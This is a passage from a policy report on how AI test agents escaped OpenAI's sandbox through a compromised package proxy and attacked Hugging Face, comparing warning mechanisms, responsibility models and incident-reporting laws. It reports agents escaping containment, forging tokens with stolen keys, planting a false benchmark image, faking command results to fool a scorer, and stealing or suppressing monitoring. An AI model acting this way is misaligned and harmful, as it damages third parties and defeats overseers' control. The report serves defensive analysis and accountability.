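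OpenAI's report says that agents in the July attack began using the package proxy to try to fetch material from Hugging Face on 8 July. If the proxy had signed its requests as traffic from an isolated test and included an emergency contact, Hugging Face would have known early in the attack that the isolation had failed. Hugging Face noticed that some agents were connecting from an OpenAI server on 10 July, but it treated them as unwanted bots. A label explaining what the server was for might have led to a phone call instead.

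Later requests would probably have carried no label. The software around the model, or a server that its traffic passes through, signs requests, rather than the model itself. Once agents were running their own programs in the container at Modal, their requests no longer passed through OpenAI's proxy. Requests made through the screenshot service would have carried that service's identity, if any.

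The July agents forged access tokens with stolen signing keys, and they might also have forged labels if the key for signing labels was on a server they controlled. Keeping that key in separate hardware would stop them from copying it, but they could still use the hardware to sign requests for as long as they controlled the server.

A hub therefore can't assume that unlabelled traffic is human. It could demand a label or proof of identity for every request, but that would shut out many ordinary visitors to a public site. Limiting the demand to risky actions, such as uploading a dataset that the hub's workers will open, would exclude fewer people, though an agent with a leaked token might still pass as the token's owner.

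Labels are most useful when agents are supposed to have internet access. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately connected its test agents to the internet, so it could have signed their requests to GitHub at its own gateway. The gateway would have had to decrypt any encrypted requests before signing them. The agent that sent its traffic through Tor would have bypassed this system unless the gateway also blocked Tor.

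### Signed records of origin

Owners can also share *provenance records*, which are signed statements about where a file came from. For a software package, a build service calculates the file's hash, or *digest*, and signs a statement that connects the digest to the source code, the build machine and the time. Before using the package, the recipient recalculates the digest and checks the signature. Owners can do the same for container images and datasets, although a dataset's record is harder to complete if its contents came from many places.

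Signed build records can expose a swapped file, but they also reveal something about how a company builds its software, and every recipient has to decide which signers to trust. From 9 July, for example, agents planted a false CyberGym image in OpenAI's package proxy so that the test system would start it as the target they were supposed to break into. That would have given them control of the target. A system that compared the image with the digest signed by the benchmark's authors would have refused to start it. The failed check would have warned OpenAI, but only when something tried to use the image, and OpenAI found no sign that anything did.

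Digests also helped Hugging Face check its published packages and container images after the attack, according to noze.

A signature proves that someone with the right key signed this exact file, but not that the file is harmless or that the signer was the key's rightful owner. The malicious dataset of 11 July would have had an accurate record of the Hugging Face account it came from, even though an agent was using that account with a leaked token. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published on PyPI, from an account it had registered itself, would also have passed a signature check. In both cases a recipient could have learned more from the account's age and usual behaviour than from the signature.

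Signatures protect even less when an attacker has compromised the signer's own systems, because a provenance record signed with a stolen key would be as convincing as a genuine one. Public logs of signatures help because an owner can search them for signatures it never made.

### When each would have given a warning

| Mechanism | Earliest useful warning | Who would have learned what | Main reason it might have failed |
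|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss reports | 27 June | Other laboratories: agents were using a package proxy as a route to other machines | The report would not have named a target |
| Signed requests from the proxy | 8 July | Hugging Face: an isolated OpenAI test was contacting it | Staff might have ignored it, as they did the server's address |
| Provenance checks on images | 9 July | OpenAI: its proxy held a false benchmark image | Nothing is known to have used the image |
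| Hub decoy planted at the laboratory | 9 or 10 July | Hugging Face: someone inside OpenAI's test was trying to use its services | The agents might not have found it or believed it |
| Reports of leaked tokens | 10 July at the latest | Hugging Face: 14 user tokens were public | The agents could have looked for other accounts |
| Automatic private matching | 10 July | OpenAI: its agents held tokens for the hub | OpenAI would have had to search its agents' messages |
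| Decoy in a worker's settings | 11 July | Hugging Face: an intruder had read the settings | The alert might not have reached anyone |
| Exchange of attack indicators | 13 to 16 July | OpenAI: its server appeared in another company's investigation | The companies did not share a channel |

These estimated dates favour the proposals, because it is easy to place a decoy well when the attacker's route is already known. The decoy in a worker's settings depends least on that knowledge, since any owner can assume that an intruder who reads a machine's settings will try the credentials there. An owner can also set it up without a partner, so it is the easiest to adopt.

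Planting a decoy from the hub at the laboratory would have given the owners the most information that none of them could have learned alone, because it could have identified the source before the break-in. Exchanging indicators would have come too late to protect Hugging Face but could still have helped OpenAI.

### Objections to sharing

Security data is often personal data. A hub's logs can show who downloaded a dataset and what they searched for, and an indicator may belong to an innocent person. The 14 leaked tokens and the Organization 1 account belonged to legitimate users, who could look like suspects if their names circulated without an explanation. The US law on sharing indicators requires companies to remove personal information that they know is not directly related to a threat. Private matching and decoys protect privacy more, because a platform owner has to reveal only the items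 that match or the decoys that someone has used.

Hugging Face gave a similar reason for running its analysis on a model it hosted itself, namely that no attacker data or credentials left its environment. Owners can keep raw logs where they are and share only the indicators they extract from them.

Trade secrets are a stronger objection for laboratories. The agents' transcripts were the most useful record of the July attack, but they also contain details of unreleased models and private tests. A competitor might learn a lot even from a list of hostnames or of the datasets a model had tried to open. Restrictions on use, like the Frontier Model Forum's, depend on the recipient's honesty. For most of the methods above, though, a laboratory can send a few strings from its transcripts and keep the rest private.

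Companies also worry about legal exposure. The Forum warns that firms will share less if they fear penalties, or if taking part in an exchange could trigger a separate duty to report. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the main source of legal protection for sharing in the US. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, the law also covers defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules.

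MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that Congress has extended the law behind that protection only until 11 December 2026. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035, and 35 business associations have asked Congress to keep that extension. In the Senate, Rand Paul insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

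A permanent law would protect a company that shares an indicator, but it would not excuse a break-in by the company's own agents. If OpenAI had shared its proxy's hostname in July with an explanation, it would have been admitting that its test had attacked someone. Decoys planted in advance partly avoid this problem, because the hub gets the alert without waiting for the laboratory to admit the attack.

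More sharing can also mean more false alarms. The Forum cautions that vague arrangements produce "low-value noise", information without the context recipients need to act on it. Many of the July indicators would not have been worth circulating. noze reports that the agents used more than a hundred single-use addresses at one public service, so each address would have been useless by the time another owner received it. Blocking the whole service would have affected its ordinary users. Stolen tokens and decoys are much more specific, so an exchange limited to them would produce few accidental matches.

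The last objection is that a central store of security data would attract attackers. The repositories HiddenLayer found are a small example. Hugging Face had sent the files to VirusTotal for a good reason, but anyone with a subscription could then retrieve copies with the credentials still inside them. Attackers also target monitoring systems. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI stole credentials for the sensors of the company's monitoring tool.

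Owners can avoid a central store by comparing lists in pairs, but this becomes laborious as the group grows. Ten owners form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. A compromise is to split the job between two organisations. Each owner would hide its indicators under a temporary mask and send them to the first organisation, which would mask them again using a secret number and return them. The owner would then remove its temporary mask and send the result to the second organisation, which would look for matches. An attacker who stole the second organisation's store of masked indicators could not test guesses against it offline without also stealing the first organisation's secret number.

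## How could responsibility be divided before an attack?

Owners can exchange stolen tokens and plant decoys cheaply, but repairs cost more. An owner may also have good reason to leave a gap open, because its precautions are worth less when an attacker can get in through another owner's careless security.

### Why owners leave gaps

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) models this problem with airlines that transfer luggage to one another. An airline can pay to screen the bags its own passengers check in, but it has no time to screen bags arriving from other airlines, so a bomb can still reach its planes through an airline that does not screen.

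The same model works for two owners of computer systems. Suppose each would lose 1,000 from a break-in. An unprotected owner has a 10% chance of a direct break-in, and a 20% chance of letting an attacker through to its neighbour. Protection costs 90 and removes both risks, but does not stop an attacker who comes in through the neighbour. A second break-in adds nothing to the loss. The numbers are invented, and the table gives each owner's expected cost.

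| | B protects | B does not protect |
|---|---|---|
| A protects | A: 90, B: 90 | A: 290, B: 100 |
| A does not protect | A: 100, B: 290 | A: 280, B: 280 |

If B protects itself, A can spend 90 to avoid an expected loss of 100, so protection is worth buying. If B does not, A's protection saves only 80, because in a fifth of cases an attacker would get in through B anyway, and A is better off not paying for it.

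Each owner therefore does best by making the same choice as the other. Both protecting and neither protecting are *Nash equilibria*, outcomes in which nobody gains by changing their own choice alone. Each owner pays 90 if both protect and 280 if neither does, but two owners that expect each other not to protect can stay unprotected indefinitely.

With these numbers, a small fine of just over 10 for unprotected owners would make protection the better choice whatever the neighbour did. A believable promise from one owner to adopt protection would also work, since the other would then want to do the same. Ordinary insurance helps less, because each insurer pays for its own client's losses no matter who caused them. Kunreuther and Heal point out that a single insurer covering both owners would have a reason to make both protect themselves.

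More neighbours can make the problem worse. If each unprotected neighbour independently adds a 20% risk, protection is worth 80 with one such neighbour, 33 with five and 11 with ten. Kunreuther and Heal found that the value of protection falls towards zero in a large computer network, where one infected machine can infect all the others. It falls much less for airlines, because a bomb can explode on only one plane. The July attack was more like the computer network case, because agents could copy a token or a method and reuse it elsewhere.

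The model assumes that owners know the risks and can protect themselves either fully or not at all. Nobody has measured these risks for the owners in the July attack, so the model explains why a sensible owner might leave a gap but does not show that any owner left one for that reason.

The problem is harder when the loss falls entirely on someone else. Suppose a laboratory's test has a 20% chance of causing a hub to lose 1,000, and the laboratory has nothing to lose. Spending 90 on the sandbox would prevent an expected loss of 200, but the laboratory would not benefit. It will leave the gap open whatever the hub does, so a promise from the hub no longer helps. The fine would have to exceed 90 to change the laboratory's decision. The hub could also offer to pay for the sandbox, but it would need to know in advance which laboratory's test would attack it.

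OpenAI's position was somewhat different because its agents also attacked its own servers, and it had to rebuild a cluster and stop work on a model. It therefore had its own reasons to invest in containment, but they did not include the cost of the damage at Hugging Face.

### The problem of many hands

After an attack, it can be hard to say who was responsible. In a 1980 article about government, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the *problem of many hands*, in which so many officials contribute to a policy that it is difficult to hold any of them responsible for the result. Thompson rejected the easy solutions of blaming whoever is in charge or blaming the whole organisation. He argued that individuals should answer for what they did or failed to do, unless they had a good excuse, such as ignorance that was not their fault.

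The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in a 1996 article. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Software errors, poor testing and missing safety hardware all contributed. Nissenbaum also warned that if people accept bugs as a normal part of software, they may stop holding anyone accountable for the harm bugs cause.

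Several organisations and individuals contributed to the July attack. JFrog wrote flawed software, and OpenAI connected it to the internet. A Modal customer left a test harness open to strangers, several people leaked their tokens, and Hugging Face kept production credentials on machines that opened strangers' files. Each could truthfully say that the attack also depended on someone else's mistake.

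Thompson's point about ignorance helps to distinguish JFrog's responsibility from OpenAI's. JFrog apparently did not know about the flaws until OpenAI reported them, whereas OpenAI staff had seen agents misusing the proxy in May and June. But those staff were not the leaders who handled the July outage, so OpenAI also had a problem of many hands internally.

### What shared responsibility models assign

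Cloud companies try to avoid such arguments by dividing security duties in advance. In Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*, the division depends on what the customer rents. A customer that rents bare machines must secure the operating system and everything that runs on it, while Microsoft secures the building, the hardware and the network equipment. A customer that rents finished software has much less to secure. Customers are always responsible for their data, user accounts, devices and the settings they choose.

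Microsoft's version for AI has three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and the way people use the application. Microsoft says whoever performs a task is generally responsible for securing it. Both versions divide duties between a provider and its customer, and neither includes a third party.

The Cloud Security Alliance has added more roles. Its *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) lists 243 security objectives, with separate guidance for model providers, companies that connect models to other services, application providers, customers and cloud companies. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes an update that increased the number of objectives to 247.

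According to Cisco, OpenAI is a founding member of the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) defines eight roles across five layers and states that every component should have exactly one accountable party. By coincidence, CoSAI approved the framework on 26 May, the day OpenAI's agents first reached the internet through the package proxy.

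CoSAI illustrates the rule with an attacker who tricks a company's chatbot into revealing customers' personal data. The model provider is accountable for the model's weakness to such tricks, and the platform provider for keeping its customers' systems separate. The application developer should have limited what the chatbot could read, and the company using it should have decided which data was sensitive. All four work on the same product, so each can learn in advance who the others are.

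CoSAI's roles are harder to apply to the July attack because most of the parties were not working together. The table gives one interpretation of how the roles would apply.

| Duty in the July attack | Role that CoSAI makes responsible | Who that was |
|---|---|---|
| Keep agents inside the sandbox | Agentic platform provider | OpenAI |
| Secure the package proxy and its internet connection | AI platform provider, including internal infrastructure teams | OpenAI |
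| Repair the proxy's software | **Nobody**: no role for makers of general-purpose software | JFrog, in practice |
| Build a way to stop the agents, and decide when to use it | Application developer; the organisation using the agents | OpenAI, in both roles |
| Control who can use the test harness | Application developer | Modal's customer |
| Keep cloud customers separate | AI platform provider | Modal |
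| Open strangers' datasets safely | Model-serving provider, the closest match | Hugging Face |
| Keep user tokens secret | The user or the user's organisation | The people who leaked them |
| Look for other people's leaked tokens and report them | **Nobody** | – |
| Warn outsiders that a test has escaped | **Nobody** | – |
| Watch the whole path across owners | **Nobody** | – |
| Pay for the damage | **Nobody**: CoSAI leaves this to laws and contracts | – |

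Most duties with a clear owner concern one party's own systems, while those without one mostly arise between parties. No one clearly had the duty to give Hugging Face the warning it needed most. CoSAI requires platform providers to report incidents, but Hugging Face was not a customer of OpenAI's research platform.

CoSAI warns that handoffs fail "when no one has full-stack oversight", and recommends a committee with a lead for each of the five layers. But the committee would sit inside one organisation. CoSAI expects that AI systems spanning several organisations will need better coordination, but does not describe how it would work.

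Assigning a duty also does not ensure that anyone carries it out. OpenAI was clearly responsible for its own sandbox, and the agents still escaped. A table like this is more useful for deciding who should fix a known problem than for finding new ones.

### Why a contract does not cover a stranger

Companies usually implement these divisions through contracts, which bind only the parties that agree to them. JFrog, Modal and Hugging Face each had terms with their own customers. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, but its agents used other people's tokens. Neither company has mentioned an agreement between OpenAI and the Modal customer whose application the agents took over.

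Kunreuther and Heal cite *H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.*, a fire case that a New York court decided in 1928. A water company had promised a city that it would supply the fire hydrants. When a warehouse burned down, its owner sued the company for failing to provide enough water. The owner lost because the company had made its promise to the city. The judgment also described a New York rule that anyone who carelessly starts a fire must compensate the owner of the first building it burns, but not the owners of buildings it then spreads to.

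That decision is old and comes from one state, and victims can often sue for negligence without a contract. But they still have to show who caused their loss, and Hugging Face could not identify its attacker until OpenAI contacted it.

Companies can extend duties further by requiring their customers to impose the same terms on their own customers. This works only if there is a contract at every step. In July there was apparently no contract between OpenAI and the operator of the CyberGym application, which the agents found on the internet.

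### What JFrog and OpenAI owed each other

JFrog and OpenAI did have a direct relationship, because JFrog was the vendor of the package proxy and OpenAI operated it. JFrog relied on OpenAI to report flaws, and OpenAI relied on JFrog to fix them.

OpenAI reported the token-renewal flaw on 6 July, the day after its responders found that someone had taken over the proxy. Agents had been using the flaw since 26 June. OpenAI staff had noticed disallowed internet access in late May, but the company mentions no report to JFrog before July. JFrog's other customers therefore depended on how quickly OpenAI understood what was happening on its own server.

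JFrog announced fixes for all customers on 27 July, 21 days after the first report. *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (JFrog, 2026) says that cloud customers were already protected and that the company had told self-hosted customers to upgrade. *Non-Admin Users Exploit JFrog Artifactory Refresh Token for Sig Admin Token* (stack.watch, 2026), a public notice of the same date, describes a flaw that appears to be the one OpenAI reported on 6 July.

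OpenAI had found other flaws by then, though it doesn't say when it made its later reports. *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* (Paganini, 2026) lists nine flaws that JFrog fixed in the July release, but the list doesn't include the one in the stack.watch notice. Willison's count of eight included only flaws that the release notes credited to OpenAI staff.

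Repairs continued after the July release. According to AhnLab's *JFrog Product Security Update Advisory*, the caching flaw that let agents plant a false CyberGym image affected versions before 7.146.35. Paganini lists 7.146.34 among the versions released in July, so self-hosted customers who installed it immediately would still have been exposed to that flaw. Version 7.146.35 also fixed a less serious flaw found by an OpenAI employee, which Lutra Security (2026) lists as published on 12 August.

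JFrog updated its statement on 5 August to say that OpenAI had been running "a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event". It does not identify the event, and none of the likely dates fits well:

- **26 June, when agents took over the proxy.** OpenAI did not rebuild the server until ten days later.
- **4 July, when the proxy failed.** The rebuilt server was running by early on 6 July, within two days. But OpenAI had protected it by withdrawing a credential and blocking certain requests, and agents got through it on 8 July using another zero-day.
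- **19 July, when an alert began the new investigation.** OpenAI took protective measures within a day, but JFrog did not announce its public fixes until 27 July.

JFrog may mean that OpenAI had dealt with every flaw known at the time, or JFrog may have given OpenAI an early fix that neither company has described. Either way, the proxy was not secure two days after the first sign of trouble.

The vendor's default settings matter too. ToolsLib (2026) reports that, according to JFrog's release notes, an attacker could combine several of the flaws into a critical attack if the operator had enabled anonymous access, which lets people use the server without logging in. This setting is off by default, and JFrog advises against enabling it on production systems.

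OpenAI does not say whether it had enabled anonymous access, but its report suggests that it had. On 9 July, agents obtained access tokens without logging in, and on 19 July they found signing-key material in parts of the proxy's cache that anyone could read. OpenAI may have enabled anonymous access because it had withdrawn the shared credential on 5 and 6 July and its workloads still needed to fetch packages. If so, fixing one flaw may have left the server exposed to other flaws.

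Neither company had set a firm deadline in advance. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) introduces a policy for reporting flaws to vendors that leaves the timetable open by default, although OpenAI can publish earlier if it believes the public interest requires it. An open timetable gives the vendor time to prepare a proper fix. Meanwhile, other operators may be running software that an attacker already knows how to break into, and they have no say in how long that lasts.

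Operators also have to keep installing fixes after the publicity ends. On 1 September, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) warned of another Artifactory flaw that attackers were reportedly already exploiting.

### Competing ways to assign responsibility

One proposal would make whoever starts a hazardous test responsible for all its effects, wherever they occur. The consultancy Forrester similarly argues that companies should treat tests of dangerous capabilities as offensive security operations. Before such a test begins, Forrester wants independent checks of the containment, rules for stopping, a named person in charge of any incident and a procedure for notifying outsiders.

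The best argument for this approach is that the tester chooses to take the risk and is usually the only party that knows about it. The tester can also read the agent's transcripts and switch it off. In the two-owner game, an owner whose neighbour was protected would spend up to 300 on its own protection, instead of 100, if it had to pay for the neighbour's losses. The main objection is that this does nothing about criminals, who will not accept responsibility for an attack. A hub that relied on laboratories to pay for accidents might also put off repairs it needs for its own protection.

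Every owner could also treat its neighbours as hostile. Kunreuther and Heal mention that the Israeli airline El Al screened bags transferred from other airlines when most airlines did not. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 began its journey in Malta, and nobody inspected the bag when it changed planes in Frankfurt and London.

An owner that checks everything no longer depends on how careful its neighbours are, and the same checks work against both laboratories' agents and criminals. The main objection is the cost. In the two-owner game, complete screening is worth up to 280 to an owner whose neighbour is unprotected, but only 90 if the neighbour is protected, because ordinary protection would then do just as well. When every owner screens everything, they pay for many of the same checks several times. A small operator like Modal's customer may not be able to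 afford them.

A platform could instead set conditions for all its users. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the airlines' trade association could have required all its members to screen bags and let them refuse bags transferred from airlines that did not. A dataset hub could similarly require laboratories to sign their agents' traffic and provide an emergency contact before testing models on its material.

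A common rule solves the coordination problem because every owner can expect the others to protect themselves too. It also saves laboratories and hubs from negotiating separate agreements. But the hub would have trouble enforcing it. The July agents used accounts belonging to people who had broken no such rule, and a hub cannot inspect a laboratory's sandbox. The hub might also write terms that barely cover its own duties, such as keeping production credentials away from strangers' files.

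Under the last proposal, whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply pays for it. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea for accidents in 1970. It encourages the cheapest repair, even if the owner who makes it would not have suffered the loss.

Which owner is liable under this rule depends on the attacker. In the earlier example with three owners, the laboratory could have stopped its own agents with one repair, while the benchmark host and the hub would each have needed two. If every repair cost the same, the laboratory would be liable. If the attacker were a criminal who was already on the internet, the host and the hub would each need two repairs, and the rule would not determine which of them was liable.

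The main objection is that someone has to work out these costs, often after an attack has made the missing repair look obvious. Kunreuther and Heal note that investigators needed months of forensic work to identify the bag that destroyed flight 103. They conclude that the cost of such investigations seems to favour leaving each party to bear its own losses unless there is clear negligence.

For planned tests, the strongest case is for making the tester responsible. A laboratory knows when a test is running and controls the routes out of the test environment, so it can often prevent harm most easily. Hubs still need to treat their neighbours as hostile, because the next attacker may not be a laboratory. Platform conditions could usefully require an emergency contact, but in July they would not have stopped agents using stolen tokens.

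### Who can stop a test at OpenAI

A laboratory that accepts responsibility for its tests still has to decide who can stop them. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a suspicious run could continue. OpenAI does not say who made the final decision or whether anyone else had to agree.

OpenAI is adding rules for misbehaving models to its existing safety incident plan. According to its technical report, the rules will specify which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, including attempts to get around another company's security, and which teams must take part in the response. OpenAI says it will clarify who has the authority to pause or end a test, isolate systems, coordinate notices to affected parties and approve a restart. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if paged staff do not respond soon enough.

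OpenAI's report describes most of these rules as future work and does not specify which roles will hold each power. CoSAI's framework is more specific. In its example response plan, an incident commander orders an immediate halt after a safety violation, and a company's security chief or another executive orders an emergency shutdown.

The rules could also fill one of the gaps in the table above by making someone at OpenAI responsible for warning outsiders about an escaped test. But OpenAI promises these warnings only "where appropriate" and has not said how soon it would send them.

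## Who must report an incident that crosses owners, and who investigates it?

OpenAI's promise to warn outsiders about an escaped test is voluntary. Rules in California, New York and the European Union require AI developers to report serious incidents to government offices, but none of these rules requires a developer to notify a company attacked by the developer's model.

### What triggers a report

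California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers *frontier developers*, companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, lists four kinds of *critical safety incident*:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and this leads to death or injury.
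- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

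The developer must report the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. On the office's form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model, so a report can concern an unreleased model.

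An analysis by the California State Assembly describes the reports as a way to track "severe or high-risk events". But three of the four definitions require actual harm, so a serious break-in that injures nobody is reportable only if it causes enormous damage or involves the kind of deception covered by the fourth definition.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's four definitions but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to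 $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), the law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, a limit that California's law does not have.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, explains how to comply. The law firm BCLP lists deadlines of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. For other incidents, a company can have up to 15 days, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The company must then send updates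 every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The EU's threshold is lower than the American ones because a cybersecurity breach can qualify without deaths or a billion dollars in damage. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a reasonable suspicion that the model disrupted critical infrastructure is enough to require a report, and the reporting period starts when the company becomes aware.

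### The 2026 dates under each rule

Agents took control of OpenAI's package proxy on 26 June, and responders discovered this on 5 July. Under the American laws, only the fourth definition could apply, since nobody was hurt and no account puts the damage close to $1 billion. The agents had bypassed a control by exchanging a shared credential for an administrator's. It would be hard to argue that this deceived OpenAI, and harder still to show that it materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI probably did not have to report the incident in California.

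The July attack is a closer case. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which agents had faked the recorded result of a command. ExploitGym measures hacking ability and is not designed to provoke deception, so the law's exception for tests may not apply. But the fakes were small trials, and in the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than human staff. OpenAI could also argue that none of this showed a higher risk of mass casualties.

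The EU's rule fits both events better. An agent having administrator control of a company's server is at least arguably a serious cybersecurity breach, and the break-in at Hugging Face almost certainly is one. The table gives the deadlines that would apply if both events were reportable. It assumes all three rules were fully in force, though New York's was not.

| Rule | Would the June takeover of the proxy count? | Deadline from discovery on 5 July | Would the attack on Hugging Face count? | Deadline from the match on 20 July |
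|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 15 days | Probably not | 20 July | Arguable | 4 August |
| New York, 72 hours | Probably not | 8 July | Arguable | 23 July |
| EU, 5 days | Possibly | 10 July | Almost certainly, unless the research exemption applies | 25 July |

The first set of deadlines would be eight days earlier if counted from the network-scan alert of 27 June, but that alert did not show that agents controlled the proxy. The California and New York deadlines for the July attack could be later than those in the table. If the reportable event was the deception, they would run from the date OpenAI learned of the faked records, which may have been after 20 July.

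A European report on 10 July would have arrived the day before a Hugging Face worker first exposed its settings, but it would have been little use as a warning because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were focusing on Hugging Face.

The public can't easily check whether OpenAI filed a report in California, because such reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The emergency office will publish only anonymised, combined information, starting in 2027.

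### Does anyone have to tell the next owner?

California's attorney general and emergency office may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. New York's office may pass one to other government bodies. Neither state's law requires anyone to send the report to an affected company. A European report must name the affected parties and describe the chain of events, so the AI Office would know which parties to contact, but the report only has to go to the AI Office.

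Hugging Face, JFrog and Modal's customer would therefore have had no right to a warning under any of these rules. OpenAI contacted JFrog and Hugging Face by choice. Older data-breach laws would not have given them that right either, because they generally require the company that lost personal data to notify the people concerned, and do not require an attacker's operator to notify the company.

Victims can report incidents themselves. California's form is open to the public, so Hugging Face could have used it on 16 July, and so could the student who caught the UK AI Security Institute's agent on GitHub. But the office only has to review reports from developers, and neither victim knew which laboratory's model was involved. The EU's code requires developers to give outsiders a clear way to report incidents to them, but this also helps only outsiders who know which developer to contact.

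New York will require each large developer to register three contact people. A hub under attack could use such a list, but the law makes the first contact responsible for inquiries from government, not from other companies.

OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants the law to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information. This describes the July attack much better than the current definitions do, but the published proposal does not mention a duty to tell the third party.

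### The European Commission and the research exemption

Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them of their incidents before making them public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). OpenAI went public on 21 July, one day after the match, so telling the Commission before then would have met the five-day deadline for the attack on Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained in The Next Web that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Both accounts can be true if the Commission did not tell Parliament.

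The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission can interview company staff during an investigation and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Later that month, the Commission sent its first information requests under the Act to more than 30 AI companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

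The Commission plans formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published on 4 December, cites people familiar with the matter who expect the proceedings to begin this month or in January. The Commission had asked both companies for details of the breaches, including whether they affected organisations in the EU. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the replies arrived on 24 November. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's annual worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

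The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) notes that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a test meant to be contained. A company could say that it never intended a real-world test, though a regulator could answer that the company's agents were still operating in the real world.

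Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that the law would need updating if the exemption covered such cases. The Commission says that internal use of a model "might constitute market placement" and that it will judge each incident separately. Lagodinsky said this does not provide enough legal certainty.

The case against a broad exemption seems stronger. Under the code of practice reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, providers of the most advanced models have to manage risks throughout development, including before release. Bloomberg's sources also suggest getting around the dispute by treating the incidents as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. About 5% of the agents in July ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and if that model was already on the European market, the exemption would be harder to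 claim for it than for the research model.

It is less clear what the Commission could achieve. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer quoted by MLex, thinks it can impose fines at most and cannot keep a model off the European market. Article 93 of the Act does let the Commission request that a provider restrict or withdraw a model, but this would achieve little for a research model that was never on sale.

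### American investigations

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used its existing powers over unfair and deceptive business practices. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) reports that the agency confirmed the subpoenas in mid-October, as part of an inquiry it began that summer. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) adds that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and people at other AI companies.

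The states have acted too. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were demanding answers from the company. California issued an investigative subpoena in October and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The suit rests on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants court orders, repayment of profits and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation.

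The complaint cites OpenAI's own count of more than 80 losses of control over its agents in tests. International Business Times UK points out that this does not mean 80 confirmed attacks on outsiders. The complaint also mentions agents that read non-public data on Australian government websites in June. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the suit also cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. That ability is much closer to SB 53's fourth definition than anything in the June takeover.

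OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out for a problem "identified by every major AI lab", as quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the claims.

These investigators can compel evidence, which outside researchers cannot do. But they look for legal violations by particular companies. None of them is responsible for publishing a full account of how an attack passed through four owners' systems, and a lawsuit may end in a settlement without producing one.

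### Six days at OpenAI

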